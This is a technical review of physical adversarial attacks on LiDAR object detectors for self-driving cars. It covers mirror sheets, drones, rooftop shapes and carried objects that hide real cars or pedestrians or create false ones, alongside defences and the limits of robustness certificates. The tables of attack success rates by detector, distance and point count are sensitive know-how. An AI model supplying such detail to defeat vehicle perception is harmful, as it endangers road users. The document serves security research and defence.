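The mirror works on all five sensors because it redirects light of any wavelength. The cloth probably failed on most of them because the rays met it at a shallow angle and it didn't absorb enough light. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the cloth worked on the VLP-16 because that sensor has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. The cloth results can't be applied directly to a person wearing such cloth, since the rays would hit an upright body more squarely.

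On the OS1-64, even the mirror's removal rate fell to 84.0% at 13 m, which the researchers attribute to an uneven handmade mirror sheet. At 11 and 12 m, the sheet lay between two rows of rays, so there were no points to remove. Water droplets on the mirror restore some of the returns, so rain weakens the attack.

### False cars made of missing points

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the attack in AWSIM, a driving simulator, with a material that returned no points. They used detectors trained on KITTI and counted an attack as successful if a detector reported an object on the material.

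| Detector | Simulated sensor | Distances with a success rate of about 100% |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | OS1-64 | 11–21 m |
| PointPillars | Pandar 40P | 11–27 m |
| PointPillars | VLS-128 | 4–12 m and 21–30 m |
| SECOND-IoU | OS1-64 | 8–23 m |
| PointRCNN | OS1-64 | none |

The range differs between sensors because their rays hit the road at different spacings, which changes how the hole looks in the point cloud. Results differ between detectors because they process points differently. PointPillars and SECOND-IoU divide the scene into cells and look for patterns across them, so empty cells can affect the result. PointRCNN first decides which individual points belong to objects. A hole contains no points to classify, and the attack's success rate against PointRCNN was 0% at every distance.

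An earlier version of the attack was less reliable. In *Shadow Hack* (2024), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues adjusted the hole separately for each of ten simulated city scenes. They fooled PointPillars in 58% of scans on average, ranging from 4% to 100% across scenes. In the 2025 study, a single design reached about 90% or more in all five scenes at distances of 12 to 19 m.

The researchers then put a mirror sheet on a real road and recorded 50 scans with an OS1-64 at each of five distances. The results table gives these success rates.

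| Distance | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The attack works outside simulation, but over a much shorter range. At 20 m, both detectors reported the false car almost every time in the simulator, compared with 0% and 12% on the road. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two detectors to noise in the real scans. The 50 scans at each distance show the same scene from the same place, so they provide little evidence of how the result would vary between roads.

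### Why the training data matter

The attack depends on how people labelled the training data. KITTI's annotators labelled cars even when other objects hid them completely, so some labelled cars have few or no points. A detector trained on KITTI can therefore learn to treat a hole of the right shape in the point cloud as evidence of a car.

The nuScenes and Lyft datasets label only objects that contain LiDAR points, and Shadow Hack failed against PointPillars models trained on either one. Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI with a rule similar to that of nuScenes and retrained the detector, which made the attack much less effective. This is strong evidence that the labels cause the weakness, since the scans stayed the same.

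Choosing a different dataset doesn't solve the wider problem. In the earlier injection tests, detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft recognised a false car from as few as 10 points. Kobayashi and colleagues also defend labelling fully hidden objects, because a vehicle needs to keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind another.

### Why an object's certificate doesn't cover a false car

A flat patch of road loses fewer points than an upright surface of the same size, because the sensor sees it at a shallow angle. From a sensor at height H, a patch of length l at distance d looks only about lH/d high. If the patch has width w, it catches about

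N ≈ (w / dΔθ)(lH / d²Δφ)

rays, so the count falls with the cube of distance. The next table applies this to one square metre of road on the Waymo grid, with the sensor 2 m above the ground. For comparison, it assumes a classifier that labels ten square metres of road at about the same distance, and applies both certificates' limits for deletions with a unanimous vote.

| Distance | Points on 10 m² of road | Lost if 1 m² returns nothing | PointCert's limit | PointGuard's limit |
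|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 1,500 | about 150 | 30 | about 460 |
| 20 m | about 190 | about 19 | 3 | about 55 |

PointGuard could cover both losses if the classifier had a label for empty road and the rest of the road still returned points. By the estimate, slightly less than one row of rays hits the patch at 20 m, so a real patch might lose a whole row or nothing.

But staying below such a limit wouldn't prevent the false car. Suppose a scan contains a real car and a pedestrian, both away from the mirror. The mirror removes none of their points, so their perturbation sizes are zero and even the weakest certificate guarantees their labels. The detector can still add a third box over the hole, and the vehicle may brake for a car that doesn't exist. This doesn't violate the certificates, because no object existed there before the attack, so there was no object cloud to certify and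 no correct label to preserve.

### Checking boxes and shadows

Kobayashi and colleagues' defence, BBValidator, counts the points in each box the detector draws and rejects the detection if there are too few, because a false car made of missing points has almost nothing inside its box. It can also raise the bottom of the box slightly so that it doesn't count road points.

With suitable settings, it rejected the false car in all 111 attacked scans. On normal KITTI scans, it changed PointPillars' average precision of 77.29 by less than 0.02, usually upwards.

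The researchers also tested a system that combined LiDAR with a camera and reported a car if either one detected it. The camera never detected a car at the mirror, but the system still reported a car in 33 of 80 scans because the LiDAR detector did. BBValidator reduced this to zero. In a separate test with a real car, the system detected it in all 80 scans, with or without the defence.

Requiring a minimum number of points could also make a removal attack more effective. Two of the settings that stopped every false car required at least 8 or 19 points in the box. By the earlier estimate, a car at 40 m keeps about five points under adaptive laser removal, so with either setting BBValidator would reject the car even if a detector still recognised it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that higher thresholds sometimes removed real cars from the LiDAR results, though the camera still detected them.

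Shadow-Catcher, an older defence, looks for points behind a detected object. A solid car should block the rays and leave a shadow, so points in that shadow suggest that the car is fake. *Shadow Hack* argues that Shadow-Catcher would miss its attack because the attack creates a region without points.

Shadows can also reveal an object that the detector missed. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), Hau, Demetriou and Lupu look for empty areas near the ground, then search for points between each area and the sensor. On 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects to their shadows, with a reported false positive rate of 11.9%. Many of the false positives were real but unlabelled objects, such as traffic lights and road dividers. The researchers simulated hidden objects by deleting their labels and leaving the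 points in place, so the test doesn't show that the method could find an object after an attack has removed its points.

### Upright mirrors that hide and create objects

Yahia and colleagues used upright mirrors, which can hide a real object or create a false one. They tested both effects with one sensor model, a 128-beam Ouster OS1-128 on the roof of a car.

In the object-hiding test, a mirror stood between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 m away. The cone's points disappeared completely at all four mirror angles tested, with two ten-second runs at each. The LiDAR recorded what looked like road continuing behind the mirror, whereas Shadow Hack leaves a hole. The Autoware software marked the cone's position as free space.

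The attack deletes every point in the cone's own cloud, so neither certificate can cover it. In the whole scan, the attack counts as modifying those points, because false road points replace them. A check for gaps in the scan would probably miss it.

Yahia and colleagues created a false object with mirrors that deflected the car's own laser pulses onto a nearby structure, which made false points appear behind the mirrors. Autoware's detector labeled these points an unknown object with the smallest mirror area, a car with 65% confidence with a larger area, and a car with 74% confidence with the largest. In self-driving tests at 8 km/h, the vehicle stopped for the false object whenever the attack succeeded. They don't give an overall success rate, and they tested only at low speed in mostly clear, dry weather.

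The paper's point counts are inconsistent. Its appendix gives a maximum of 25 false points for the smallest mirror area and over 400 for the largest, at the same angle, but a table of simulated attacks lists about 200 for the smallest area. The simulated car braked hard in all three listed cases, with about 200, 55 and 25 false points, and the car behind hit it each time.

The simulation added false points without removing any real ones. On a real road, a mirror also blocks the view behind it, so a false point often replaces a real return and counts as a modification. For a stretch of road that returns 200 points, the limit is four points for PointCert and about eight for PointGuard, so 25 false points would exceed both limits even if every one were an addition.

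## How many points change when a physical object is placed in the scene?

An object placed in the scene changes about one point for every ray it intercepts. The total can range from a handful of points to nearly every point on the target. In one physical test, two drones added 6 to 10 points to each scan, and a detector missed the car near them in 88.5% of scans. A certificate could cover that many changes to a nearby car's point cloud, but it wouldn't have helped in those scans because the detector never picked out the car's points for a classifier to label.

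Researchers have hidden road users by attaching a specially shaped object to a vehicle, by placing ordinary objects at calculated positions near it, and by changing the shape of the target itself.

### One change per ray

Unless the object leaves a LiDAR shadow, each ray it intercepts produces a new point. That point is a modification if the ray used to hit something farther away, and an addition if it used to hit nothing.

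Suppose an object intercepts A rays and all of them return to the sensor. If D of those rays previously returned from something else, the object adds A points and removes D. D can't be larger than A, so the perturbation size, max(A, D), is always A. The background affects the type of change but not its size. The type still matters for PointCert, because its theorem covers twice as many additions as mixed changes.

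As an example, we can put a flat panel, 50 cm square, upright on the roof of the car from the earlier estimates. On the Waymo grid, a panel 10 m away intercepts

N ≈ (0.5 / (10 × 0.00237)) × (0.5 / (10 × 0.00554)) ≈ 21 × 9 ≈ 190

rays. At 40 m, it intercepts a sixteenth as many, or about 12.

If the sensor is 2 m above an open road, the rays that hit the lower half of the panel at 10 m would otherwise have hit the car's roof or the road. Those that hit the upper half would have reached the road only beyond 75 m, where the Waymo data end. The panel therefore causes roughly as many modifications as additions. At 40 m, almost all the rays would have passed over the car and hit nothing within 75 m, so nearly all 12 changes are additions.

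The next table compares the panel with the certificates for the car. It assumes that the vote is unanimous, the software groups the panel's points with the car's, and the panel hides none of the car's own points.

| Distance | Points added by the panel | Points on the car | PointCert's limit | PointGuard's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 190 | about 2,060 | 41 | about 90 |
| 40 m | about 12 | about 130 | 2 | 5 |

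The panel exceeds both limits at both distances. It has about 9% of the area of the car's rear, so it adds about 9% to the car's points. This percentage is the same at any distance, because the panel and the car lose points at the same rate as they get farther from the LiDAR. The panel would have to be less than half as large to stay within PointGuard's limit, and about a fifth as large to stay within PointCert's.

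The panel's 12 points at 40 m are far fewer than the 100 added points in PointCert's published result, but that result is for clouds of 10,000 points.

### An optimized shape attached to a car

The number of changed points doesn't show how much harm an object does. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) simulated objects on a car's roof. The optimized shape hid most cars from some detectors, while a plain sphere of the same size had little effect, even though both would intercept a similar number of rays.

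Their method represents the object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. It calculates where the LiDAR's rays would hit the mesh, adds those points to a driving scan, and runs the detector. It then adjusts the mesh to lower the detector's confidence in every box that overlaps the car, and repeats this over many scenes. This produces a single shape that works on different cars, unlike earlier attacks that needed a new shape for each scene.

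Tu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, using scans from KITTI. The validation set contained 6,544 cars. They optimized a separate object for each detector.

| Detector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PIXOR, using only whether each cell contains a point | 77.3% |
| PIXOR, using the density of points in each cell | 80.9% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

These rates may overstate how often a car disappears completely. Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of their combined area. A box in roughly the right place but of the wrong size could count as a miss, even though a vehicle might still brake for the car.

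The attack's success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero when the car was near the sensor and rose as the car moved away and returned fewer points. PointRCNN can propose a box from every point, so hiding a close car means suppressing many proposals. Close cars were also the hardest to hide from the version of PIXOR that records only whether a cell contains a point, but they were the easiest to hide from the version that records density.

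Tu and colleagues limited the object's size but didn't report how many points it returned. They allowed it to be larger than the panel in the example, so its point count could exceed both certificates' limits for the car. Their simulation also keeps the points the object should have hidden, so the attack only adds points. A real object would also modify some.

Ordinary cargo caused some missed detections even without optimization. A couch hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases and a canoe in 26.9%. Optimizing their shapes, which changed them by a few centimetres at most, raised these rates to 68.6% and 59.5%. The optimized chair hid the car in only 23.3% of cases. A separate classifier still recognised the altered objects as couches, canoes and chairs nearly every time.

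### Why optimized shapes work less well on real sensors

Changes of a few centimetres can easily fall between two rays. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, explain that the optimization's effect is in the mesh's vertices, the corners where its triangles meet. A LiDAR takes a limited number of samples and usually hits the surfaces between the vertices. Two rays 0.2° apart land 17.5 cm apart at a distance of 50 m, and the LiDAR records nothing between them.

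Irregular surfaces make the problem worse. When the vehicle moves slightly, a ray that hit the tip of a protrusion may now hit its base, so the LiDAR measures a noticeably different distance. The same object then produces a different point cloud, which may no longer fool the detector.

To measure the loss, *AE-Morpher* used Tu and colleagues' method to make 200 optimized objects for each of two detectors. Every object hid a car at 15 m when its point cloud was calculated directly. The paper then tested the objects in a driving simulator with a more realistic LiDAR. It also tested simplified versions with larger flat surfaces, whose recorded points change less when the rays shift. The table shows the share of objects that still hid the car.

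| Distance | PointPillars, original shape | PointPillars, simplified shape | PointRCNN, original shape | PointRCNN, simplified shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46.5% | 51.5% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| 14 m | 45.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| 15 m | 46.0% | 84.0% | 58.0% | 80.0% |
| 16 m | 34.5% | 41.0% | 44.5% | 50.5% |

More than half of the original objects for PointPillars failed at the distance they were designed for. Simplifying the shapes helped considerably at 15 m, but moving the LiDAR back one metre cut the success rate against PointPillars from 84% to 41%.

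A simplified object placed on a real car hid the car from PointPillars in 71.4% of scans as a 16-beam LiDAR slowly approached from 12 m. A plain object of the same material never prevented detection. A second test, with a different car and mounting place, reached 80.8%. These tests show that the attack can work outside simulation, but only at short range and low speed. The researchers used only one LiDAR and expect that several might weaken the attack.

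A shape that no longer fools the detector still intercepts about as many rays as one that does. It therefore changes about as many points, so the object doesn't come within a certificate's limit just because the attack fails.

### Ordinary objects at calculated positions

Objects whose shape doesn't matter avoid much of this problem. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) looked for positions near a car where a few extra points make a detector miss the car. The search tries many positions, measures how much each one lowers the detector's confidence, and keeps the smallest set that hides the car. It needs the detector's output but no knowledge of how the detector works internally.

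The attack works because a detector relies heavily on a car's outline, and a car in traffic often returns few points. A few extra points near the edge can therefore make the whole shape look less like a car. Adding points where the search found little harmful effect slightly raised PIXOR's confidence.

In simulation on 200 KITTI scans, the attack hid the car from PIXOR up to 93% of the time, using an average of 5.3 positions. Each position held a random cluster of four points, so the attack added about 21 points on average. More than half of the successful attacks needed one or two positions, or at most eight points. The researchers also tested three other detectors on 100 scans.

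| Detector | Success rate | Average number of positions | Approximate number of points, at four per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-PointNet | 89% | 3.0 | 12 |
| VoxelNet | 71% | 5.6 | 22 |
| PointPillars | 74% | 6.0 | 24 |

Larger objects worked slightly better. With 25 points in each cluster, the success rate against PIXOR rose from 82% to 94% in a test that used a less extensive search. Shifting the clusters by 15 cm reduced the success rate only from 82% to 78%. The same shift reduced the success rate of the rooftop object, which the researchers had recreated for comparison, from 77% to 43%.

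They then tested the attack by placing two drones in the scene and scanning it with a 64-beam LiDAR mounted on a car. Each drone returned three to five points. The car approached the target at about 7 km/h from three directions in two locations, producing 801 scans. The next table shows how often PIXOR missed the target.

| Distance | From the left | From behind | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|
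| 25–30 m | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| 20–25 m | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| 10–15 m | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| 5–10 m | 83% | 82% | 79% |

The attack became less effective at close range, where the target returned more points, but still succeeded in about four in five scans. The main limitation is that Zhu and colleagues had to scan the location beforehand with a similar LiDAR, and positions calculated for one street may not work on another. The physical test used only PIXOR, so the results for the other three detectors come only from simulation.

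### Changing the shape of the target

Changing the target's own shape affects far more points. *OBJVanish*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), hides a pedestrian by changing what the person carries. The method uses a text-to-3D model to generate combinations of a person and everyday objects, simulates how a LiDAR would record them, and searches for those that lower a detector's confidence. For the physical tests, the researchers restricted the search to combinations they could build from 13 real objects.

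In the first tests, run in the driving simulator CARLA, changing a pedestrian's body model or reflected intensity affected some detectors but not others. Adding objects had a much larger effect. Across three simulated scenes, six detectors found ordinary pedestrians in 76% to 96% of cases, but pedestrians with added objects in only 10% to 38%.

The physical tests used a 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary vehicle in an autonomous driving test area. In the main setting, a person walked towards the vehicle, and the attack succeeded in 81.6% to 90.6% of cases, depending on the detector. When the person walked across the sensor's view, the success rate fell to 72.0% to 83.2%. With 32 beams, the success rate was 90.6% to 96.2%, so a denser LiDAR made the attack less successful but didn't prevent it.

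Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no box, or only a box that overlapped the true one by less than 0.1. This is stricter than the overlap test for the rooftop object. But it also counts pedestrians that the detector would have missed without an attack, and in the simulation it missed up to 24% of ordinary pedestrians.

A carried object in front of the body stops each ray earlier, so every point it covers counts as modified. If the object extends beyond the body's outline, it also intercepts rays that would have passed the person, and each of those rays modifies or adds another point.

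On the Waymo grid, about 160 rays hit a pedestrian at 20 m. If carried objects covered half the body, about 80 of the 160 resulting points would change, and a completely new outer shape would change them all. With a unanimous vote, PointCert could certify this cloud against only one modification, and PointGuard against about six. More beams would produce more points on the pedestrian, but the attack would change the same share of them.

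An earlier experiment reshaped a standalone object instead of a person. According to Guesmi and Shafique, LiDAR-Adv optimizes a mesh by simulating how a LiDAR records it. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object that Baidu's Apollo software missed in every one of 36 scans from a moving car. Apollo also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 scans.

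An object built in its final shape has no obvious original point cloud for comparison. If it were compared with a box of similar size, nearly every point would count as changed. A classifier could also certify the unusual object's own cloud, but the certified label might be wrong.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

These studies use different sensors, detectors and definitions of a hidden object.

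| Work | Main target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | car | no box overlaps the true one by more than 0.7 |
| *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* | car | every box that overlaps the car has a confidence below a threshold, set at 0.7 for the PIXOR simulation |
| *AE-Morpher* | car | the detector doesn't report the car at its default confidence threshold |
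| *OBJVanish* | pedestrian | no box overlaps the true one by at least 0.1 |

*AE-Morpher* compares its best success rate against PointPillars, 83%, with the 74% that Zhu and colleagues published in an earlier paper, which didn't specify a distance. The difference of nine percentage points is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger than the other.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that inconsistent set-ups and different hardware have made these attacks difficult to reproduce. Their open-source framework separates the elements of an attack from the particular LiDAR and provides common procedures for simulated and physical tests. They also transferred simulated attacks to a real LiDAR. A common procedure could also make it standard to report the number of changed points, which most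 papers on these attacks leave out.

### How a detector can fail while the certificate holds

The two drones added 6 to 10 points to each scan. For the car on the Waymo grid, PointCert could certify 41 added points at 10 m and 10 at 20 m, and PointGuard could certify about 90 and 20. If a classifier received the points of the car and drones together and its vote were unanimous, its certificate could therefore cover the attack.

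The limits would be lower for the sensor in the drone test. Its 64 beams cover 45° vertically, compared with 20° for Waymo's roof sensor, so fewer than half as many rows of rays would hit the car. If the beams were evenly spaced and the azimuth steps were as fine as Waymo's, the car at 10 m would return about 900 points. PointCert could then certify 18 additions and PointGuard about 40, both still more than the drones added.

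The result would look even better if the software gave the classifier only the points inside the car's true box. The drones were outside that box, so unless they blocked rays to the car, its point cloud would not change, the perturbation size would be zero, and any certificate for the car's label would hold.

But the software isn't given the true box. PIXOR has to find the car in the full scan, and the extra points lowered its confidence so much that it discarded its predicted box. The software then has no point cloud of the car to send to the classifier. The classifier's guarantee is still mathematically correct, but the vehicle has no label to act on.

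### Removing the placed object from the scan

Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on data with random shapes placed on cars, then optimized a new rooftop attack against it. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, while average precision on normal scans rose from 74.37 to 74.92. Training with shapes adjusted to fool the detector reduced the success rate to 10.8% but slightly lowered average precision.

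The same idea worked less well against objects at calculated positions. After Zhu and colleagues trained PIXOR with random clusters around cars, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. They reduced this to 34% with a different training method, which penalised low confidence when extra points appeared around a car's edge. The rate rose to 59% when the attacker searched more positions. Protecting more positions during training could make the detector less accurate on normal scans.

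A later defence tries to remove the object's points before they reach the detector. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider placed objects a particularly practical threat because they are cheap and flexible. The group presented its next defence in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Two of that paper's four researchers, Yi Zhu and Chenglin Miao, had worked on the drone attack.

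The defence looks for suspicious regions in each scan and uses a generative model to predict where the surface of a hidden vehicle should be. It then removes nearby points that don't belong to that surface, and the cleaned scan can be passed to any detector. The defence doesn't need to know the number, shape, size or position of the placed objects in advance.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report high detection rates and very short delays in simulated and real environments, and describe their method as the first real-time defence against this type of attack. Their detection rate is the share of attacked scans in which the defence recovers the hidden vehicle, and their runtime is the average time per attacked scan. Neither measures how often the method would remove genuine points or create a false vehicle in ordinary traffic. The method also has no certificate, so a new attack might get past it.

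The tests concern hidden vehicles, and removing points may be much less useful for a pedestrian reshaped by carried objects. Filtering out the drones' points leaves the car's own points in place, but filtering out the points from the carried objects doesn't recover the parts of the body that those objects blocked from the LiDAR.

An object that intercepts A rays, D of which used to return from something else, has a perturbation size of A. A filter that removes all of the object's points reduces this only to D, because it can't recover the returns that the object blocked. For the panel at 10 m, the perturbation size of the whole scan would fall from about 190 to about 90. At 40 m, where the panel mostly adds points in front of empty space, it would fall from about 12 to nearly zero.

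## Does a certificate for a single object protect a detector that reads a whole driving scan?

A certificate for a single object does not protect a detector that reads a whole driving scan. The published certificates guarantee the label of one object whose points are already separate from the rest of the scene. A detector has to find the objects first, and an attack can make it miss a real car or report a false one without changing any certified label. In simulated attacks on nine detectors, removing every point in a 20° sector hid the target vehicle at least 94% of the time. No published certificate appears to cover a LiDAR detector against added or deleted points.

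### One object or a whole scan

In the PointCert and PointGuard tests, every input was a single object with thousands of points, and the classifier had to choose the correct label from 40. It didn't have to decide whether an object was present or where the object ended.

A scan from Waymo's roof LiDAR has up to about 170,000 rays, and a car may return 2,000 points or 37, depending on its distance. Rain lowers the count further. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, report only 50 to 100 points on a target 13 m away, depending on how hard it rained. PointCert would divide those points into two to four groups of 25, and could certify against one or two added points. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues also report that 10 to 20 well-placed points can create a false car.

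The outputs also differ, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a detector returns any number of boxes. In *COMMIT*'s notation, each box has three numbers for its centre, three for its size, one for its heading, a label and a confidence score. An attack can change any of these, or the number of boxes.

| Effect of the attack | Does a certificate for the object rule it out? |
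|---|---|
| A real car gets the wrong label | yes, if the classifier receives the car's points and few enough have changed |
| A real car gets no box | no, because the classifier receives no cloud |
| The box around a real car moves | no, because the classifier receives different points |
| A box appears where there is no object | no, because there is no earlier label to preserve |

In the last case, a certificate could protect the label "car" on a car that doesn't exist. Suppose an attacker injects 500 points in a convincing shape, and the detector draws a box around them. If all 20 of PointCert's groups vote "car", the certificate correctly guarantees that adding ten more points won't change that label.

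### When the box moves

A vehicle could run a certified classifier on every box its detector draws. The guarantee would then depend on the detector drawing the same box with and without the attack.

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union, the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. For two equal boxes of width w, one shifted sideways by s, it equals (w − s)/(w + s). A 30 cm shift of a box 1.8 m wide gives 1.5/2.1, or 0.71. Many tests require 0.7, so they would still count this as a correct detection. But the shifted box leaves out a sixth of the car's rear, which is about 85 of the 510 points at 20 m, more than the loss of 10 points that PointCert can certify against.

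The choice of coordinates causes a bigger problem. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, centre each object at the origin and scale it to a standard size before passing it to their network. If a driving system centred each cloud on the detector's box, moving the box by one centimetre would change the coordinates of every point. Every point would then count as perturbed, and no useful certificate can cover that many. Using the sensor's own coordinates would avoid this, but the classifier would have to recognise cars at every position in the scan.

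### Nine detectors under simulated attack

*ATLAS*, published in June 2026, provides the broadest evidence about how current detectors respond to these attacks. It contains more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 Waymo driving sequences, each about 20 seconds long, and covers six versions of the injection attack and six of the removal attack. In each version, runs of 32 normal scans alternate with runs of 32 attacked ones, so each attack lasts about 3.2 seconds.

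To test injection, the benchmark copies the recorded points of a real vehicle into another scene, 15 to 20 m ahead of the car. The false vehicle either stays a constant distance from the moving car or stays fixed in one place on the road. An attack succeeds if the detector draws a box that overlaps the false vehicle's true box by at least 0.7. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the nine detectors.

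| False points | False vehicle moves with the car | False vehicle stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 7–14% | 14–23% |
| 300–500 | 12–31% | 26–49% |
| 500–1,000 | 10–39% | 32–54% |

By the earlier estimate, a real car at this distance would return roughly 500 to 900 points, so the largest attacks supply about as many points as a real car. The smallest resemble a mostly hidden car. Extra points didn't always help the attacker. CenterPoint, the oldest of the nine detectors, reported the moving false vehicle slightly less often with 500 to 1,000 points than with 100 to 200.

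To simulate a removal attack, the benchmark selects a real vehicle, follows it from scan to scan, and deletes points in a sector centred on it. The share of points deleted comes from the adaptive removal attack that Sato and colleagues tested on the AT128. A removal attack succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the vehicle's true box by at least 0.7.

| Sector width | Points deleted in the sector | Vehicle missed |
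|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 68–90% |
| 20° | 100% | 94–100% |
| 30° | 99% | 79–97% |
| 40° | 98% | 79–97% |
| 50° | 90% | 51–77% |
| 60° | 90% | 50–77% |

The result at 20° follows almost directly from the set-up. The simulation deletes every point in that sector, so a detector that reads only the current scan has no points from the vehicle unless the vehicle extends beyond the sector. The results for the wider sectors are more informative because the detectors still receive a tenth of the points.

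These rates include only the scans in which the simulated attack fired, and an attacker on the road would sometimes fail to fire. As in the tests of placed objects, they also count an attack as successful when the detector would have missed the vehicle anyway, or when it put the box in roughly the right place. On a 4.5 m car, a box of the right size that is 80 cm too far forward scores just under the 0.7 threshold. The same threshold makes injection look less effective than it is, since a badly placed false box can still cause braking.

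### Better detectors resist removal but accept more false cars

Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that detectors that score better on normal data tend to resist removal better and injection worse. The next table lists the detectors by their Waymo average precision without an attack. The injection column covers injections of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place.

| Detector | Scans used | Score | False vehicle reported | Missed, 20° sector | Missed, 60° sector |
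|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

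When the researchers ranked the detectors by their resistance to each attack, those that ranked higher against one tended to rank lower against the other (R² = 0.87). But the table suggests that the number of scans matters more than the score. DSVT, which reads one scan, accepts fewer false cars and misses more hidden vehicles than CenterPoint-4f, which reads four. DSVT also scores almost five points higher, so it should accept more false cars if a better score were the cause. The four detectors that use several scans share a first stage, because MSF and PTT start from CenterPoint-4f's proposed boxes, so they provide fewer than four independent cases.

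The detector's output depends largely on the current scan, so earlier scans help little during an attack. With a 40° sector, CenterPoint-4f missed the vehicle about 47% of the time after one attacked scan and about 90% after four. When the next scan was normal, the rate fell to about 15%, even though three of the four scans in memory still came from the attack.

*ATLAS* offers another explanation for the false cars. Developers often train detectors on scans into which they have pasted objects from other scans, sometimes in places where a real LiDAR couldn't have recorded them. An injection attack produces a similar scan, so the detector may have learned to accept the injected object. To investigate, the researchers added a memory module to PHiM that predicts which parts of the scene contain objects. The module made removal attacks slightly less effective in all six settings and injection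 attacks more effective in five of the six. These results fit the explanation, but a direct test would require training the same detector with and without pasted objects.

A detector's robustness also depends on how it divides up the scan. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested detectors on nuScenes and Waymo and found that the ones that sort points into vertical columns resist small shifts well but are vulnerable to injected points.

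Standard scores barely change under the injection attacks. PTT scored 74.9 without an attack and between 74.7 and 75.0 under all six versions of the attack, even though it reported the false vehicle up to half the time. The score averages over every object in the scene, so one extra car has little effect. Filtering out uncertain detections wouldn't solve the problem, because for most detectors and settings, at least 20% of the false vehicles had a confidence above 0.7.

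Cameras didn't prevent either attack. LoGoNet combines camera images with LiDAR, but it still missed every target in the 20° test, even though the simulation altered only the LiDAR data. It uses images mainly to improve what it extracts from the LiDAR points and doesn't explicitly check whether the data from the two sensors are consistent.

### Do these results refute the certificates?

An attack would refute a certificate if it changed a point cloud's label while staying within the certified perturbation size. *ATLAS* couldn't produce such a case, because none of its nine detectors has a certificate. A detector that reports a false car in 54% of attacked scans is therefore not evidence about whether PointCert's vote works as proved.

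The benchmark does show that attacks too large for the certificates matter in practice. Its smallest injection attack uses 100 points, whereas the limits given earlier were four and about eight added points for a stretch of road that returns 200. The simulation drops some of the injected points, so fewer than 100 may reach the detector, but the number would have to be far lower to fall within either limit.

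A detector can also still find an object after a removal attack deletes more points than any certificate covers. An attack on a 60° sector would remove about 460 of the 510 points on a car at 20 m, three times as many as PointGuard can certify. The four LiDAR-only detectors that read a single scan still found the target in 23% to 29% of attacked scans.

All of this evidence comes from simulation. *ATLAS* calculates which rays a false object would intercept and applies removal rates from one commercial sensor to data from Waymo's own LiDAR. Its researchers say the ranking of detectors still needs to be tested with real spoofing equipment.

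### What certificates for segmentation and detection cover

Some certificates apply to more than one label per cloud. Segmentation labels every point or pixel, which is closer to what a vehicle needs. But *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes segmentation robustness as relatively underexplored compared with classification.

Fischer and colleagues certify the label of each point separately and let the system abstain on points whose label is unstable. One version of their guarantee covers small shifts in the points' positions and another covers rotations, but neither covers added or deleted points. At one of their settings, the total shift allowed works out to about 0.17, on a scale where the farthest point of the object is at distance 1. On a real car, that would let one point move about 43 cm, or all 2,048 points move about 1 cm each. A laser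 can move a point by tens of metres. The tests involved labelling the parts of single computer-designed objects, not finding objects in a street.

*TPC* (2022) also certifies the labels of an object's parts against rotating, shearing and twisting the whole object. Its segmentation test used 64 points per object.

*MMCert*, by Wang and colleagues, is the only one of these that counts changes, but its driving test labels road surface, not objects.

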